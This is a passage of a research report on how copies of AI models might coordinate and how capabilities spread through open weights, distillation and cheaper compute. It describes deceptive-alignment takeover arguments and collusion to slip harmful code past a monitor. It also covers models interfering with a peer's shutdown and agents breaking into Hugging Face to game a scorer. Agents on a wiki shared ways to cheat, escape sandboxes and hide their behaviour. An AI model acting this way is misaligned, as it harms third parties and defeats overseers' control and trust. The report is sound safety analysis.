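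Hubinger also expected little warning of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it can safely stop. A lone deceptive model might act too early, because another model might act first or the developer might replace it with one that has different aims. Copies with the same aims have less reason to hurry, so they can all wait for the best moment to act together. By then it may be too late to stop them.

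A commenter on the post replied that systems might share algorithms but differ in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use, and that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task and doesn't change whether it tries to do what its user wants. Later evidence favours the commenter. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

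The commenter also pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can conflict if each pursues something for itself. Two instances with the same weights and the same willingness to help compete when their users both want the last seat on a flight, because each is trying to help a different user.

The commenter also doubted that misaligned models would all have the same wrong goals, and expected warnings from models too incompetent to hide their deception. Hubinger thought that developers would probably catch such models in training and not release them. Another participant defended Hubinger's conclusion, arguing that if models learn to deceive, and to judge whether they could take over, before they are able to take over, the first attempt may succeed. The original commenter replied that smaller deceptions, such as tricking a chief executive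 out of a company's money, should come earlier and would serve as a warning.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Copies might cooperate even if they cannot communicate, provided each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Philosophers study this reasoning with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the two players are exact duplicates. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the first player's points.

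| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice can cause. The choice can't affect the twin, and defecting earns more whatever the twin does, so the player should defect. Under evidential decision theory, the player should consider what it can expect given each choice. If twins nearly always choose alike, it can expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate.

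The twins don't have to match perfectly. If q is the probability that the twin makes the same choice, cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better when

3q > 5 − 4q

which means that q must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

For language models there is a complication, because each instance picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose an instance knows that its model cooperates 90% of the time in this situation. Its own answer then gives no information about the twin's, since the twin cooperates 90% of the time either way. The answer is evidence only if the instance doesn't know the model's tendency. If it considers a 95% rate and a 5% rate equally likely, its own choice to cooperate makes the higher rate far more probable, and the chance that the twin also cooperates is

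0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.9

This is above the threshold, so evidential reasoning favours cooperation.

In principle, thousands of isolated instances could use the same reasoning to act on a cue they would all notice. Each would have to know that the others are copies in a similar position and care about the joint result. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) gave language models a large set of questions about such problems, and the more capable models tended to favour evidential reasoning, but answering questions about copies is much easier than coordinating with them.

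### How context pulls instances apart

The twins in the thought experiment face the same choice with the same information, but working instances seldom do. One may have spent days on a task that can't be done, while another has just started an easy one. Their roles may also be opposed, as when one has to find faults in the other's work. Instances that kept learning after deployment would differ still more.

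In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described preliminary experiments, run after the incident, that measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and supporting software of OpenAI's commercial products. A developer can therefore greatly change every instance's behaviour without changing the weights. But if all instances get the same new prompt, their behaviour remains correlated.

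### Experiments on models and their copies

How well an instance can recognise a copy's writing depends on the test. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models pairs of summaries, one of them the model's own, and GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Know Thyself?*, asking models to name which of ten models had written a text. Only four of the ten ever named themselves, and accuracy was seldom better than chance. Most guesses went to the well-known GPT and Claude families. An agent that finds unlabelled text on the internet faces something closer to the second task, so it probably can't tell from style alone that a copy wrote it.

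Models also tend to rate their own answers highly when they act as judges. Some of this is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. To separate justified preference from bias, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems with answers that a program could check. Models often still preferred their own answer when it was wrong, and stronger models did this more. Bad work could therefore get past a reviewer that is another instance of the same model, even if the reviewer has no intention to help, because both instances may make the same error.

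What a model is told about the other players can also affect its behaviour. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. When told they were playing against themselves rather than another AI agent, models contributed more under some instructions and less under others, so they did not consistently favour their copies.

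Järviniemi (2025) tested coordination without communication in *Subversion via Focal Points*. One instance of a model wrote instructions for a programmer, and another, isolated from the first, wrote instructions for a monitor. Their assigned goal was to get one harmful program past the monitor while it caught all the others, which required them to choose the same secret signal independently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed because its instances chose different signals, but it sometimes succeeded with a non-obvious signal. Because the experimenter assigned the goal, the experiment tested the instances' ability to coordinate, not their willingness.

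A model's willingness to help another agent may depend more on their history together than on whether they are instances of the same model. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models sometimes interfered with another AI agent's shutdown without being asked to protect it. They did so more often when the agent had a record of cooperating with them.

### Traits that pass between related models

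*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), reports an effect that depends on shared weights. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" with the same starting weights on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

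The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, for a mathematical reason. If both start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any text also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. The student can therefore pick up traits unrelated to the text.

The trait did not pass on when the researchers put the numbers in a model's context without training the model on them. Instances of a deployed model therefore can't spread traits to each other in this way by exchanging messages. But a developer that trains its next model on its previous model's output may pass on faults without noticing. This gives some support to Hubinger's expectation that successive models will be aligned to a similar degree, at least when they share a starting point.

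### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of unauthorised cooperation between instances is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to study it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

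The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified security flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken in. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

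The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. The agents had the same weights, had read the same paper and made the same mistake, and their messages reinforced it.

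Some agents hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent shared a way into the company's systems, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In total, about 700 agents joined. Early the next day, a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the attack wound down. The investigators couldn't establish why the agents stopped.

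The table shows the motives found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
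| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning favours | 21 |

In about 60% of cases the main motive was to understand the scorer, and in about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most agents had both motives. An AI model assigned these categories, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

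The agents coordinated as well as making the same choice at the same time. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Agents took charge of separate parts of the attack and developed rules for claiming tasks, pausing work and vetoing proposals. These rules sometimes failed. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before it went ahead with a risky plan.

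Some agents also ran experiments that might end their own run and could benefit only the others, who would learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing budget left, and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. The risks these volunteers took are the clearest evidence of a shared goal, but many of them thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had little to give up. One agent that still expected to pass removed its experiment minutes before submitting because the experiment might have spoiled its result.

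Having the same weights did not help the agents identify one another. After one accidentally posted under another's name, they began signing important messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had published keys for this and sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warned that it might have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They found no case in which it lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, but the investigators think the group achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not.

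### The German wiki

An earlier case came to light only in September, when Sydney Von Arx and other researchers discovered that AI agents had been using DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports more than 15,000 edits sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide the agents' behaviour. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names that the agents had chosen. The number of instances may differ from the number of names, since one agent may use several names and several agents may share one.

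*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that the researchers think the agents had to look up information on the web. The agents exchanged answers mainly to succeed at this task. The programmer Simon Willison adds that their tasks seem to have had a time limit, which would give them a reason to leave notes for others. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

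Roughly half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and the company said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the researchers have since found ten more sites that agents used to communicate. No one has yet traced most of these sites to a company. Without knowing which models posted, outsiders can't tell how many of the agents on any site had the same weights.

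### Shared weights or shared tasks?

The Hugging Face attack shows that agents don't need identical weights to cooperate. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and both groups used the same board. Some agents formed teams with others that had the same task, which they called "exact duplicates", but agents didn't organise themselves by model.

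Whether an instance took part also depended largely on its task. No model had solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. Most instances of the same models had solvable tasks or less time to explore, and never took part.

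But the weights did give every instance the same habits from the start. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate. It also found that agents had occasionally set up improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this. Agents did not have to recognise a copy to cooperate with it, as long as the agent reading a message was also inclined to help.

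Shared training may also explain why none of the agents tried to alert a human, even though many wrote that the attack was outside their task and at least one refused to join. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of trying, there would have been about a 1 in 170,000 chance that none did. Adding more instances of a model doesn't add the variety of judgement that a large group of people would have.

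Both models came from one developer, which limits what their cooperation can show. The number of agents launched on each model isn't public either, so the 95% may reflect how many of each OpenAI started rather than how willing they were to cooperate. A better test would give the same impossible tasks to agents from several developers and compare mixed groups with groups of copies. If the mixed groups cooperated as much as the copies, shared tasks would be enough to explain the behaviour.

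The incident is also relevant to Hubinger's prediction about warnings, because a population made up almost entirely of one model gave a very visible warning. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. But Hubinger was writing about models that hide their aims until they can act safely. The Hugging Face agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and rarely considered how to avoid detection by people.

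## How fast does a capability spread once it exists as weights?

A capability can spread without anyone copying the weights, if another company trains its own model on the first model's outputs or reaches the same ability independently. Epoch AI estimates that in the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, although developers trained the open models separately from the closed ones.

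| Route | What the recipient gets | What it costs the recipient | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The weights | A download, and hardware to run them | No |
| Leak or theft | The weights | A break-in or a dishonest insider, then only a download for everyone else | Websites can remove public copies, but private ones remain |
| Distillation | Examples of the model's output | Access to the model, and training a model of one's own | The developer can close accounts, but the collected outputs remain |
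| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that it can be done | A full development effort | No |

### Published weights

The Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the full weights on 27 July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* calls it the largest open language model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On some benchmarks it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest American flagship models. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 TB and takes a little over six hours to download at 1 gigabit per second.

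Someone who downloads the weights gets everything the model learned and can train it further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists benefits for users, who can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. But the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible when the model has dangerous abilities. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

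### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those on private drives. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model is 130 GB and takes about three hours to download on a household connection of 100 megabits a second.

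A public leak has much the same technical result as a release, but without a licence. The lack of a licence would make a large company hesitate to build a product on the weights, but wouldn't deter a criminal. A thief who keeps the file secret spreads the capability to only one more organisation, and may have good reason not to share it. The same would be true at first if a model moved its own weights off its developer's servers.

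### Distillation without permission

A company that can't get the weights can still pay for the model's answers and train its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

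Anthropic says the companies mainly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gives the new model worked steps to imitate. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and clues in their infrastructure, and that industry partners confirmed some of its findings. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

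Anthropic didn't give the length of the exchanges either. Even at 10,000 tokens each, which is long for a single reply, 16 million exchanges would come to 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges would equal about 0.01% of that text. All 16 million would cost $4 million at an assumed $25 per million tokens. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, though a few good examples may help a lot in the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Anthropic claims that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. To test this, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's outputs.

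Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment. TechInformed reported that none had responded publicly when its article appeared. China's Ministry of Commerce later responded to a similar charge against Kimi K3. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times.

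The evidence on whether Kimi K3 was distilled is mixed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. An analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, mentioned in The Insider, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That is consistent with distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from Claude conversations posted online. ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) notes that Fable became public only 15 days before K3, and that some observers doubted this was long enough. The short interval is not evidence against distillation from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had alleged in February. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that other researchers said the accusers had shown no evidence. Ruberry's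 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

Unlike someone with the weights, a distiller has to come back to the developer for each new model, which gives the developer repeated chances to cut off access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But resellers make it hard to cut distillers off. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

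### Independent rediscovery

A company that works alone has to pay for its own training run, but the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Published research contributes to this decline, and developers can learn from a competitor's product what is worth trying.

The time open-weight models take to follow closed ones has varied widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Llama 3.1-405B, matched GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview began the shift to long reasoning, and only four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, though R1 did not fully catch up.

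Efficiency gains alone seem too slow to explain the recent lags. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. If training efficiency improves sixfold per year, 173 days would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.3. The remaining factor of five could come from unusually good methods, distillation, training aimed at the benchmarks, or errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

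### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI's four-month lag is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at release on the stricter test.

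The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open model can therefore be four months behind by one measure even though a frontier developer took about twice as long to cover the same distance. The index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) has a similar limitation. In June it put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 that much earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

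Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. And the index covers only models with enough public results, while the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. The estimate also counts time from a closed model's release, not from when its developer first had it.

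In July 2026, AISI measured the lag in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert some 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. The published lag of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but understates V4-Pro's lag on the longer one. When a model stopped partway, AISI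 couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long task.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that this narrowing did not show whether open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later results suggest that open models did not catch up quickly. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index.

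A model that is months behind can still do serious harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Whether a six-month lag is long enough depends on how quickly people install fixes and on what the older model could already do.

### From the data centre to a gaming computer

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that a single top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier (text reproduced on Longterm Wiki). Epoch compared the best models that fit on such a card, those with up to 40 billion parameters, to the best models of any size. It used four measures: two sets of exam-style questions, an index of several benchmarks, and a ranking by users' votes.

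The small model matches the old frontier model's scores on these tests, but it is not a copy. A different developer has usually trained it from scratch or distilled it from a larger model. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. None of the four measures tests whether a model can work on a project for hours. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so a 40-billion-parameter model fits only when compressed to about half a byte per weight, which leaves about 12 GB for contexts.

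The estimate is also more than a year old. It predates the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and small models may not reproduce that jump as fast as they reproduced earlier gains in answering questions.

### Does efficiency help followers or leaders?

Cheaper training lets more organisations reach a given level of capability, but it also lets the leaders go further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. Both result from a rise in what they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. Compute efficiency rises when chips do more computation per dollar and when better algorithms need less computation. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5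 in 2021.

Their model has three kinds of developer: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. When a new ability first becomes possible, only the large investors can afford to train a model that has it. As efficiency improves, the others reach it in turn, but by then the large investors have moved on. If budgets stay constant and everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, the follower's delay is

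ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is the ratio between the two budgets and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With a budget 100 times smaller and a sixfold gain each year, a follower is about 2.6 years behind. The delay never shrinks, although every ability eventually reaches the follower.

Pilz and colleagues describe an important exception. If a task has a performance ceiling, as recognising handwritten digits does, the leaders can't improve further and the followers catch up. In contests, however, even a small advantage may be decisive. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use better models, and more or faster instances of them, to defend others against attacks by weaker models. They warn that this defence may fail where attack is inherently easier. For example, a very capable model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

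Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the ceiling applies much more widely. They start from a formula for the lowest loss that a training run of C FLOP can reach:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

A model's loss falls as compute grows, but never below 1.7. The paper compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 a year with a leader that starts at $1,000 and whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year. Each year, cheaper chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

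The leader pulls ahead at first, but then both approach the same minimum loss. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader spends $336 million on training. By the twentieth it would have to spend about $113 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, so its budget would have to stop growing at that rate long before then. Slower growth in spending would make the gap smaller, which would strengthen the conclusion.

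But the meek developer also falls further behind in time. After ten years it has as much effective compute as the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is nearly five years behind, up from a year and a half when the gap in loss peaked. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, a fixed budget buys steadily better models, and a richer developer reaches each level first. They differ on how much that lead still matters.

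Loss may be a poor guide to that. Gundlach and colleagues find that the lead lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, they are almost equal on a single step, but the first completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and the second 8%. The formula also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. In reinforcement learning, models learn from their own attempts instead, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion applies to it. Much of the recent progress in coding and hacking comes from this kind of training.

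They also model a user who has a fixed budget for running models and doesn't train any. They assume that the same price per token buys, in effect, a model nine times as large each year. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, training a model nine times as large takes 81 times as much compute, so in their model the user's options improve much faster than the frontier and soon include the best model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark result falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models were catching up with the best ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their data on models of a fixed size were inconclusive, with some signs that the gap might be constant or growing.

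The four-month lag of open models doesn't settle the question, because Moonshot and Z.ai are not meek developers in this sense. They train with thousands of times more than $1,000, and their budgets have grown. The lag does show that users can skip much of the wait for cheaper training. Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers have only the models they train themselves, but once a large company publishes its weights, someone with $1,000 has the same model.

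### From copyable to widely available

Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB of memory for its weights alone, equal to the combined memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. Three servers with eight H100 GPUs each would hold the weights and leave about 0.5 TB for contexts. At the prices in Palisade's study, renting them would cost roughly $60 to $100 an hour, or between half a million and a million dollars a year.

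Most people don't have to pay this themselves. If 500 customers of a hosting company share the three servers, each pays 12 to 20 cents an hour plus the company's margin. Hardware limits how many people can use the model at once more than it limits who can use it. Chinese companies can publish weights for the whole world and still struggle to run enough instances for their own customers. Days after it launched K3, Moonshot had to suspend new sign-ups because it lacked computing power. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, appealed in February for help with a shortage of computing resources. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

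A hosting company can also monitor its customers, so someone who wants to misuse an open model may prefer to run it privately. The price of doing so would exclude many individuals, but not a well-funded criminal group or a government. They may not need the largest model either. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated company network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

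For closed models, how easily weights can be copied hardly matters to outsiders as long as the developer keeps the file secret. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored well above every open model in Epoch AI's comparison, and customers could use them only through an interface their developers control. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind system for mathematics as unreleased. People can get around such restrictions, as the 24,000 accounts suggest, but an account gives them only the model's answers, not its weights, and the developer can close it.

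The restrictions also give defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which people with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before a similar ability is available without safeguards. That period is useful only if defenders get access early. If a developer withholds a model from them too, they lose part of that time while competitors keep working towards the same ability.

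## Could running a model become too expensive for many instances?

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone copy them, but every instance still needs computing power. The number of instances that can run at once is

available compute ÷ compute per instance

If each task took a thousand times as much inference, the same chips could handle only a thousandth as many tasks, even though the weights would be just as easy to copy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at the same time. If each agent needed a thousand times as much memory, that would fall to between 33,000 and 171,000.

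Using a thousand times as much inference per task cuts the number of tasks the chips can finish per day about a thousandfold, whether the model makes more attempts or reasons for longer. With repeated sampling, a thousand attempts at a task occupy a thousand streams of text. If the model instead writes a thousand times as much reasoning before it answers, the chips can run about as many streams as before, or fewer if memory for the longer contexts runs short, but each stream takes a thousand times as long to finish.

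### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if most further AI progress came from inference scaling, or using more compute on each task at run time to get better results. Journalists had reported that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. OpenAI had also just shown that its o1 model solved more mathematics problems when it used more inference compute.

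Ord uses a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase (10^0.7, or about 5 times) in pre-training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference is then worth about 25 times as much pre-training. A developer that wants this improvement can get it in two ways:

- It can train a larger model. For a run of the same length it needs 25 times as many chips, and the new model takes about five times as much compute per token, since that rises with the square root of training compute. The enlarged cluster can then run five times as many instances as the old cluster ran of the old model.
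- It can keep the old model and the old cluster, and use 100 times as much inference on each task. The cluster can then handle a hundredth as many tasks at a time.

The resulting systems are about equally capable, but the first developer can run 500 times as many instances. Ord's own comparison is simpler and gives a factor of 100.

He concludes that if earlier trends had continued, the first AI systems to match people at most work might have cost far less than human labour, and their developer could have used the profits to rent more chips and run more copies. But if the systems need a lot of computing power to run, he thinks they may at first cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy.

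Stolen weights would also be worth less. A thief still has to pay for inference and avoids only the cost of training, which by Ord's figures falls by about three quarters each year for a model of fixed ability. At the rental prices in Palisade's study of self-copying, an instance that costs $1,000 an hour would occupy 250 to 400 H100 GPUs. Running a model that had copied itself out of its developer's data centre would cost the same. Ord expects high inference costs to make open-weight models both less useful and less dangerous.

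Expensive inference protects less against someone who needs only a few tasks done. Ord notes that a user can choose how much inference to use on each problem. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated company network costs $46. At a thousand times that, an attack would cost $46,000, which a government or a large criminal group could afford for an important target. Expensive inference would do more to prevent attacks on thousands of companies at once.

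Ord expects extra inference to help most with tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks that take people a long time. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023 that developers would have more capable versions of their models that used too much inference to offer widely. They suggested that companies might use these versions for their own AI research.

### Inference used in training

A developer can also use heavy inference while training a model, then train the model to reach similar results without it. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It combined a neural network, which suggested moves and evaluated positions, with a search that called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search made the program much stronger but required much more computation.

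DeepMind had the program use search to play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, which gave it better moves to learn from. By the end of training, the program had played 4.9 million games, or about 196 rounds.

With search, the final version had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so training had put a professional's skill into a single pass through the network. Search added skill that training had not captured, since a gap of 2,130 points means that the version with search should win more than 99.99% of games between the two.

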